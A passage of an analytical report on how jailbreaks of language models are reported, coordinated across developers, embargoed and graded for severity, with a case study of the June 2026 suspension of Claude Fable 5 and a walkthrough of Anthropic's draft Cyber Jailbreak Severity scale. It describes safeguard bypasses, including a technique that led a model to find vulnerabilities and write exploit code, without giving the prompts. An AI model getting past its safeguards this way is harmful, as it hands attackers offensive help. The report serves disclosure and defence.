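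*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes in more detail what happened when Rivasseau reported one problem to three companies. He wrote to Anthropic's user safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback. He then emailed individual researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One replied, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it to the right teams.

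Rivasseau writes that he found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, though by 7 May the company's bounty policy listed a dedicated address for jailbreaks. His experience supports Longpre and colleagues' finding that researchers often don't know which channels exist, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that getting attention can depend on reaching the right person.

OpenAI handled Rivasseau's report better. He submitted it on 20 May through the company's general form for reporting content, and within days he was corresponding with support staff, who passed his findings to the responsible teams without asking him to apply to a bounty programme. Also on 20 May, he sent Google two reports with details and screenshots through Gemini's built-in tool, but received no reply to either.

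The companies may have acted on the report without replying. By early June, one of Google's models appeared to give less harmful detail than before. Anthropic's next major release also included a change like one that Rivasseau had recommended. He would like to believe that his report played a part, but he doesn't know. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read her email, so she has little basis for deciding when it is safe to publish.

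These accounts come from only a few people, and a company may handle other reports differently. But the two accounts of Google's tools agree, and all the failures involved routes where the company had not specifically committed to answering reports about jailbreaks. A promise to acknowledge each report within a few days, and to say when a fix is in place, would be a small burden on a developer. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days.

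### One report for several organisations

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website, so that researchers could describe a flaw once and send the same report to everyone concerned. It accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system, so researchers don't have to work out first whether a company would call what they found a vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard the site as a first step towards an independent clearing house, which they would eventually like to receive jailbreak reports for all developers.

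The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the answer to the last question is yes, the normal process stops, and the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions follow.

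Suppose Marta, the doctoral student whose technique worked on both a hosted model and an open-weight one, used FLARE-AI. Nobody has yet been harmed, but an attacker could use her technique, so the site would treat her report as a vulnerability report. She would next identify both models and, if she wished, give her contact details. The site would show her the developers' relevant policies to help her say which rules the models' behaviour might violate.

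Later questions cover what harm the flaw could do and to whom, what an attacker would need, how to reproduce it and whether the reporter plans to publish. Marta would have to complete only six fields but could fill in up to 30. The form has separate questions on severity for individuals and for society, because academics pointed out that subtle misinformation might hardly affect one person but do serious damage across a population. The designers also changed a heading from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the original seemed to accuse the reporter of wrongdoing.

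In the last step, Marta would download a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The site would suggest recipients based on her answers, probably including both developers and CERT/CC, and she would choose among them. By default the site doesn't store reports, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles a report. The report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Specialists review it and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. They can check whether other products share the weakness, which a single researcher seldom has the time or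 contacts to do. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, though Rivasseau notes that jailbreaks don't normally receive one.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced the site on 1 July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For other recipients, it produced the report and a list of where to send it. Even this could save a good deal of work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations through their separate forms could take a day or more.

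OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on FLARE-AI's design, but that doesn't commit them to answering the reports that arrive through it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to establish whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs. The site also can't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. A participant in Anthropic's biological bounty who used it to send her jailbreak to CERT/CC without Anthropic's consent would be breaking the programme's rules.

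## How should disclosure work when a flaw has no complete fix and affects several developers?

A shared form can get a jailbreak report to every developer concerned, but the developers still have to decide what would count as a fix. With ordinary software this is usually obvious. In July 2026 three security researchers got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through them, the company's internal code. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the researchers' report. The researchers date the break-in to 25 July in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), which they published 50 days later, on 13 September, when the details were presumably of little use against OpenAI.

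Disclosure goes smoothly when a flaw is either present or absent, a known company is responsible for it, a patch fixes it and somebody can check the patch. Jailbreaks fit all four conditions poorly.

### Success rates

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states, and that people expect them to make some mistakes. Telling the maker of a spam filter that it missed one email achieves little, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some mistakes are so serious that even one is unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that flaws in these models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, but can be easy to exploit.

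A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a report needs to say how often it succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent. If a developer then reduced it to 1 per cent, an attacker would succeed about 10 per cent of the time with ten attempts, but about 63 per cent of the time with a hundred.

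Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers close suspicious accounts. The arithmetic still shows that a jailbreak isn't fixed just because it has become less reliable. Where a single answer could do great harm, as with some biological questions, even a low success rate is a serious finding. A useful report also gives the model version, the requests the researcher tried and the safeguards that were running.

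### Partial fixes

According to Cattell and colleagues, dealing with a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. None of these is guaranteed to remove the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the most advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found a way past the safeguards of every one, although the level of protection varied between companies (UKTN, *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds*, 2025).

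Blocking the reported prompt may be the least useful response. The news site CyberScoop reports that US and UK government researchers found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic considered it so severe that it restructured the whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it.

A developer can replace the patch notice with a statement of what it changed, how far the attack's success rate fell and what weaknesses remain. It should also report how many more harmless requests the model now refuses, since a developer could defeat almost any jailbreak by refusing nearly everything. The finder and other affected developers need the full statement, but the public version can leave out the remaining weaknesses.

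### Retesting

Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model, unlike people who run ordinary software, often can't look up which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem after the developer has changed the system. If a researcher's prompt stops working, she doesn't know whether the developer repaired the weakness, blocked her exact words or flagged her account.

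Cattell and colleagues propose that the reporting system keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them automatically, including on later versions of the model, because a fix to one version may not carry over to the next. This is a good way to catch flaws that return, but it suits ordinary errors better than deliberate attacks. A classifier trained on the reported prompts will probably pass a test made of those prompts, but it may still miss the different ones an attacker will try.

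Retesting therefore also needs someone to look for new variations, preferably someone who didn't design the fix. Government testers are well placed to do this. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI have given it deep access to their models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An ordinary finder has only her user account and whatever the developer chooses to tell her.

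### Several owners

Software flaws can also have several owners. Longpre and colleagues point to the Vultron protocol, a formal scheme from 2022 that models a multi-party disclosure as a series of states, so that a coordinator can track what has happened and what remains to be done.

Jailbreaks make this coordination harder. A shared software flaw usually comes from shared code, and a coordinator can ask who uses that code. A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code, so finding out who is affected requires testing it on each model, which may break the terms of service. The developers can't install a common patch either, because each has its own model and classifiers. They can still alert each other to the problem and share examples of the attack and advice on which defence worked.

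### What the proposals would change

Cattell and colleagues mainly address disputes between a finder and a developer. Under their scheme, the developer publishes a document describing what its system is for, how well it should perform and which problems it doesn't expect to solve within a year. A flaw is unexpected behaviour that falls outside this description. The finder submits examples, and the developer checks whether they support her claim and whether the behaviour breaches the document. It can reject the report if her examples are unrepresentative.

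If the developer rejects a researcher's report, she can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to her. In ordinary disclosure, her only recourse would be to go public.

The weakness of this scheme is that the developer writes the document. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for now, so a developer could list them among the problems it can't solve and so exclude them from scope. Cattell and colleagues say that widespread uses of a model should come within scope even if the developer never planned for them, but this rule helps less with neglected attacks than with neglected uses. A measurable promise would be better. They suggest that the maker of a malware detector should state the detector's error rates, and a language model developer could similarly state how often its safeguards should withstand a given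 number of jailbreak attempts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) gives more attention to flaws that transfer from one system to another. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, two of the paper's co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, list its main recommendations: standard flaw reports, clear rules of engagement for testers, a safe harbour, and a central hub to collect and analyse flaws.

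*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how a coordination centre could direct reports through subscriptions. Meta might subscribe to everything labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to everything that affects cybersecurity. Subscriptions would spread reports quickly, which is a drawback if a report includes a working universal jailbreak. The centre could instead tell subscribers only that a problem exists, and send the method separately to the people who will repair it.

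The British proposal is more cautious. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published "From bugs to bypasses" on 2 September 2025, arguing that disclosure programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their principles: a programme should define what counts as success, the developer should deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce.

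The two agencies also warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't alone make a model safer. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports their concern that a developer without mature security management might mishandle the reports it receives. The agencies leave open how developers should mitigate the weaknesses and how they should cooperate on attacks that work across models. Leaving these questions open is reasonable in an early proposal, but they are the two difficulties that most distinguish jailbreaks from software flaws.

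Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the most extensive proposal. Their clearing house would be an independent organisation that accepts jailbreak reports all year, confirms submitters' identities and grades every report by a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could also hold shared examples for training developers' classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay them from a fund that the developers provide, and release statistics on how common jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to respond.

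A clearing house would put someone other than the developer in charge of the timetable, which neither the British principles nor Cattell and colleagues' panel would do. It would also require the most cooperation, because developers would have to pay an organisation whose statistics may embarrass them and accept that it will tell the government about their failures. The suspension of Fable 5 gave them reason to worry about such reports. The clearing house would need an agreement with governments about what happens after a report, or developers would have a motive to stay out.

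### Sharing among developers

The leading American developers already have a private channel. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*), though sharing is voluntary. *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things the agreement covers, along with threats to the models and dangerous capabilities.

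The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in the Forum's information exchange. These companies may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The Forum also made legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange between competitors within competition law.

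The developers have used the channel, but outsiders don't know how much. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but gives no count of either. A brief that followed in May credits the sharing with concrete improvements across member firms, also without figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of use made public. Yearly totals of jailbreaks shared and defences changed would reveal little sensitive information.

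Even heavy use of the exchange would leave gaps. The six companies don't include SpaceXAI or the many smaller developers whose models may have the same weaknesses. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Outside finders also have no part in the exchange. They can report a problem to one member and hope that it tells the others, but they have no right to know whether it did.

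The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators. That is a reasonable argument for keeping early warnings informal, but a poor one for handling a serious universal jailbreak entirely through informal channels, because the people the jailbreak endangers have no say in them.

### The US government's clearing house

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, instructed the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, which AI models now find in large numbers, and to confirm the flaws and help distribute patches. This isn't the institution that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and participation is voluntary.

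The White House launched the clearing house as Gold Eagle on 14 July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that officials declined to name the participating companies. The White House announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

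A month later there was still little public evidence of what it had achieved. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that submissions enter through VINCE, CERT/CC's existing coordination system. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of a thousand projects.

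These criticisms matter for jailbreaks because FLARE-AI also sends reports to CERT/CC. A surge in software flaw reports could delay the few jailbreak reports in the same system, unless the attention brings CERT/CC enough money to handle both.

Luta Security objects that no central body can set one patching order that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. This would probably be less of a problem for a jailbreak clearing house, because a few developers repair hosted models and their customers install nothing. The danger of theft is at least as great, though, because attackers could use a stolen collection of universal jailbreaks immediately. The clearing house should keep full methods only as long as it needs them for repairs and retests, and store them separately from the system that receives reports.

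### How long should an embargo last?

Waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw is a software convention, and there is little evidence that the period suits hosted models. Cattell and colleagues cite one case with dates, from 2023, in which Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. Because that case involved one developer and a data leak, it doesn't show how long three developers need to weaken a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions.

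Software embargoes have to allow for customers who are slow to install patches. Developers of hosted models can deploy a fix themselves, which is a reason for a shorter embargo. But retraining takes longer than adding a filter, and a published attack may still work after a partial fix. A single deadline can't account well for both quick deployment and slow or incomplete fixes.

Researchers should set one deadline for announcing that the weakness exists and decide separately when, if ever, to publish the method. A reasonable default is to announce the weakness 30 days after all the affected developers have received the report. This is close to the limit in the EU's code of practice, which normally allows publication to be delayed by up to 30 business days. A developer that needs longer should explain what it is doing and propose a date. The method should stay private at least until retests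 show that reworded versions of the attack also fail. If it concerns biological weapons, it may have to stay private permanently.

Attackers already have plenty of reason to believe that a search can succeed, so they learn little from an announcement that one has. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in July that the AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The news came out as the model reached the public.

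All the developers should receive notice at the same time where possible, so that one company's announcement doesn't catch another unprepared. If someone else starts using the jailbreak, the embargo has lost most of its purpose, and the coordinator should warn everyone immediately. The slowest developer should not be able to postpone the announcement indefinitely, since that would reward it for doing nothing.

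### When a developer does not answer

If a software vendor ignores a reported flaw, the finder can publish the details, and users can at least switch off the vulnerable program or change its settings. Publishing a jailbreak would also put pressure on the developer, but it wouldn't give anyone else a way to protect themselves.

If one developer doesn't reply, the researcher should first try another route, such as a security address or a named employee, and keep a dated record of both attempts. After a week or two without a reply from a person, she can ask CERT/CC or a government institute to contact the developer. If the developer still hasn't replied by the announcement date, she can name it, say what kind of harm the jailbreak allows and give the date of her first report, without revealing how the jailbreak works.

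Barton-Cooper did roughly this after SpaceXAI failed to respond to his report. He described the episode publicly ten months later, without giving the method. Ten months is too long a wait for others to copy, but the content of the disclosure was about right. A customer choosing between developers would want to know that one of them had ignored a report about chemical weapons.

A developer that replies but denies that there is a problem needs different treatment. The finder may be wrong, particularly if she tested an unusual configuration or misjudged how dangerous the answers were. An independent panel would help most in these disputes.

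### A jailbreak in three models

Suppose a researcher, Ines, finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder admitted her to its private bounty programme and required her to sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Birch has an address for jailbreak reports, and Cedar has only a feedback button.

The timetable below compares disclosure under present rules with disclosure through a clearing house that all three developers recognise. In both cases, someone else independently discovers the jailbreak and posts it on day 40.

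| Day | Under present rules | With a clearing house |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ines reports the jailbreak to Alder. | Ines reports it to the clearing house, which has already confirmed her identity. |
| 2 | She finds that it also works on Birch's and Cedar's models, and asks Alder for permission to tell them. | Specialists reproduce it on all three models. |
| 3 | Alder is considering her request. | The clearing house notifies all three developers and the relevant government body. |
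| 7 | Alder blocks her prompts. | Alder and Birch block the prompts and share examples for training classifiers. |
| 21 | Alder refuses permission. Birch and Cedar know nothing. | A retest finds that reworded prompts still work on Birch's model, so Birch retrains its classifier. Cedar has not replied, and the clearing house contacts its security team. |
| 33 | Nobody makes an announcement. | The clearing house announces the weakness, names Cedar as unresponsive and withholds the method. |
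| 40 | The stranger's post exposes Birch and Cedar, which start work on a defence. | The stranger's post mainly endangers Cedar's users. |
| 90 | Ines still cannot discuss her finding. | Ines publishes an account without the prompts. |
| 120 | Alder releases a new model, and outsiders do not know whether the weakness has returned. | A retest finds that the weakness has returned in Alder's new model, and Alder repairs it. |

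The clearing house can't force Cedar to act, so it doesn't protect Cedar's users. Its main advantage is that it gives Birch 37 days' warning. Birch could get the same warning under present arrangements if it and Alder both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and Alder chose to pass the report on, but Ines couldn't ensure either.

As with FLARE-AI, Ines could use the clearing house only if Alder's confidentiality terms allowed it. Alder could also let her notify other affected developers without waiting for a new institution. She could then write to Birch on day 2.

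## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who decides?

Ines's jailbreak was clearly serious because it was universal, but most reports are harder to rank. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one finding in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic thought it showed routine defensive work, while the government thought it justified cutting off every foreign national who used the model. They had no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since drafted one, and the Fable 5 case is a good test of it.

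### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use them. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

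On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. Kahn's follow-up article says it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the government heard about the report.

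An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. that day, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true, but they leave different impressions of who was being unreasonable.

At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

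The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to CyberScoop, the return resulted from an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation.

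### What each side thought the jailbreak showed

Anthropic based its argument mainly on comparisons with weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had got past the block on probably harmless requests, which are refused as a safety margin, and had exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos unusual.

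Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its account of them became less flattering over time. On the night of the order, it mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code in its fuller account on 30 June. One exploit that Haiku could also write is hardly alarming, but Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so Anthropic should have included it in the first statement if it knew about it then.

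The administration's case is harder to assess because so little of it is public. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details and officials offered only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. There was some basis for treating Mythos as special, since Kahn reports that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated environments the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

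Most of the outside experts quoted in the press sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's report and agreed that the jailbreak was easy, but thought the abilities it exposed were ones defenders need every day. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, asking the government to rescind the order. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order cartoonish. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, pointing out that Anthropic had spent months warning publicly that its technology was dangerous.

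Moussouris is the most useful of these sources because she had read the report, but she read it at Anthropic's request. The letter's many signatories worked for many companies, so they independently support the general claim that other models can do this sort of work, but their support is not a replication of Anthropic's tests. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

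Much of the argument arose because Anthropic and the administration were assessing different things. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak had actually given an attacker. The administration seems to have asked what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed completely, and to have taken the jailbreak as a sign that they might. If that was its reasoning, it hardly mattered that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because officials believed that GPT-5.5 would be less dangerous than Anthropic's model if both lost their safeguards.

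That worry is reasonable, because when someone finds one weakness within days of a release, there may well be others. But a small weakness is only modest evidence of a large one, and there was also evidence against a large one. Anthropic says that its own staff, private organisations, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. This claim also comes from Anthropic, though the two governments could have contradicted it.

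A short pause to check Amazon's claims would have been defensible. Officials had a warning from a large technology company about a model that its developer had once considered too dangerous to release widely, and they couldn't know how bad the problem was. It is much harder to defend an order that gave no technical reasons and left the public without the model for nearly three weeks.

### The draft scale

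Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale on 2 July. It is developing the scale with its Glasswing partners, which include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four measures.

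| Measure | What it assesses | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Help that weaker models or ordinary tools already give | Expert-quality results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
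| Ease of weaponisation | How much work separates knowing the technique from carrying out an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter has kept secret | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill with language models. A technique would score low on both if an expert in prompting needed weeks to reproduce it and it then helped only novice hackers. Unreliable output also reduces capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which three.

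The grader normally adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. A jailbreak therefore counts as severe only if it adds to existing risk. One that gives attackers nothing new may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't make anyone much less safe.

The grader may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, the developer cannot expect to fix it quickly, or the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another known weakness. The rule is sensible because developers will apply the scale to their own products, and it stops them from lowering a result they find awkward.

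*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack is rated CJS-0.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate that timing matters. Log4Shell was a flaw in a free component that a huge number of programs used to log their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

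Suppose that a jailbreak had enabled a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, but the technique would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only for this flaw, and zero for discoverability if the finder had kept it secret. The total might then have understated the danger, because this one flaw exposed servers all over the world. A grader could have raised the level for that reason, since Anthropic's examples of grounds for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

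Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a current model to find the same flaw. Every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but in the second the attacker could have found the flaw without the model.

This is right about Log4Shell, but not necessarily about the jailbreak. A technique that gets a model to find a known flaw might also get it to find an unknown one. To score the technique fairly, a grader has to test it on problems that other tools can't solve. Otherwise the score will depend on which examples whoever found the jailbreak happened to choose.

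### Scoring Amazon's report

If Anthropic's tests are accurate and representative, the capability gain in Amazon's report was zero. The finding, which led the government to suspend a model with hundreds of millions of users, would then be rated CJS-0 regardless of the other measures.

The other measures would have mattered a great deal if the gain had been above zero at all. Amazon's researchers found more than one vulnerability, so the technique would probably have scored some points for breadth. Moussouris thought it was simple, so it would have scored high for ease of weaponisation. It would also have scored high for discoverability, because Anthropic gives full marks to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and the press described this one within days.

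| What further testing might have shown | Capability gain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models find the same flaws as easily, and the technique reaches nothing harder | Zero | CJS-0 |
| Weaker models find the same flaws, but need much more time or expert help | Low | Above CJS-0, perhaps well above, because the technique was simple and soon public |
| The technique also finds flaws in other software that no other available model can find | High | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

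Anthropic's published results support the top row but don't quite rule out the others. The company reports that other models could find the same flaws, but doesn't compare how long they took or how many attempts they needed. Those comparisons matter because, as Mitchell explains, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. If so, that would rule out the bottom row, but the company doesn't say how widely it tried the technique on harder problems.

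In her defence of the model, Moussouris wrote that the weakness couldn't meaningfully be fixed, because any attempt would make the model worse at defending software. The draft scale, however, treats the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise the severity level. The same fact could therefore support both her view that Anthropic should leave the behaviour alone and the government's view that the model shouldn't be available. The draft should make clear whether a grader can raise a finding's level once a zero has ended the scoring.

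CJS-0 still looks like the most probable score. The security professionals' letter makes it plausible that other models could do the work, and nobody in the government has published a test showing otherwise. But the result depends on whether a single measure is scored zero or one, and Anthropic had a great deal to lose if the answer was one. An independent group should have rerun the comparison, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was well placed to do it. Anthropic says that the centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but that finding doesn't show what the jailbreak added.

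The repair is consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the danger. When the new classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the repair barely hinders an attacker. The classifier also now flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging, which makes the service less useful to ordinary programmers. This may have been worthwhile to get the model back, but it's hard to see much gain in security.

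### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak is scored by comparison with existing tools, so its score can fall even if nobody fixes it. A technique rated CJS-3 in July may be rated CJS-0 by December if other developers have released equally capable models. The lower score correctly reflects the technique's marginal risk.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help already available becomes awkward when several developers do it. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers from Ines's case, all sell models that can find software flaws that are very hard to spot, and that Cedar's safeguards are poor. Alder and Birch can each give a jailbreak of their own model a low score because Cedar's model already offers the same help. Each new report then looks unimportant even though hacking has become easier for everyone, and Cedar, the least careful of the three, has set the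 standard for the others. If Cedar releases its model with open weights, nobody can restore the old baseline.

A grader should record the date of every score and the tools used for comparison, and give two numbers. The first is how much capability the jailbreak adds to what is already available, which shows how urgently the developer should act. The second is how dangerous the jailbroken model is in absolute terms, which governments need to know even if other models are just as dangerous. The baseline for the first number should include only help that attackers can get. A rival's model that would block the same request doesn't count unless somebody has a working way past its safeguards.

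### Developers grading themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers are tempted to score serious jailbreaks low, because they like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing and such jailbreaks are embarrassing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that developers listen to its reports but dispute the severity, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. The people who find jailbreaks are tempted to score them high.

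The rule against lowering a level doesn't solve this problem, because a developer that wants a low result can give a low score for capability gain initially. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an independent expert hear appeals. If the developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off on the decision, and the override would appear in published statistics. This is a good proposal because it lets the developer act quickly but makes a habit of undergrading visible. A clearing house that graded reports itself would go further.

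Before anyone relies on the scale, its designers should also have several groups, including some with no connection to the developer, score the same ten reports and compare the results. If the groups disagree by two levels, the scores will seem more precise than they are. Capability gain needs the most attention because a single point there can decide the result.

Even an impartial score wouldn't determine what should happen next. Anthropic promises to begin deploying mitigations immediately for the worst class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch important reporting channels around the clock. The draft doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer should withdraw a model or a government should order its withdrawal. A CJS-0 score in June would have given Anthropic a better argument,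 but the Commerce Department could still have issued its order.

### Beyond cybersecurity

The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, and some of its assumptions would work badly in biology. A grader can test whether GPT-5.5 detects a software flaw by giving it the software, but it would be irresponsible to test whether a jailbroken model helps a novice make a pathogen by having the novice make one. Estimates of capability gain in biology therefore depend much more on expert judgement and partial tests.

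Breadth would also need to be scored differently. A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. That is usually fair because one vulnerability is usually a limited problem, but a jailbreak for a single dangerous pathogen may be catastrophic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on standards for other catastrophic risks, and suggest building on existing ones such as BioTIER for biology.

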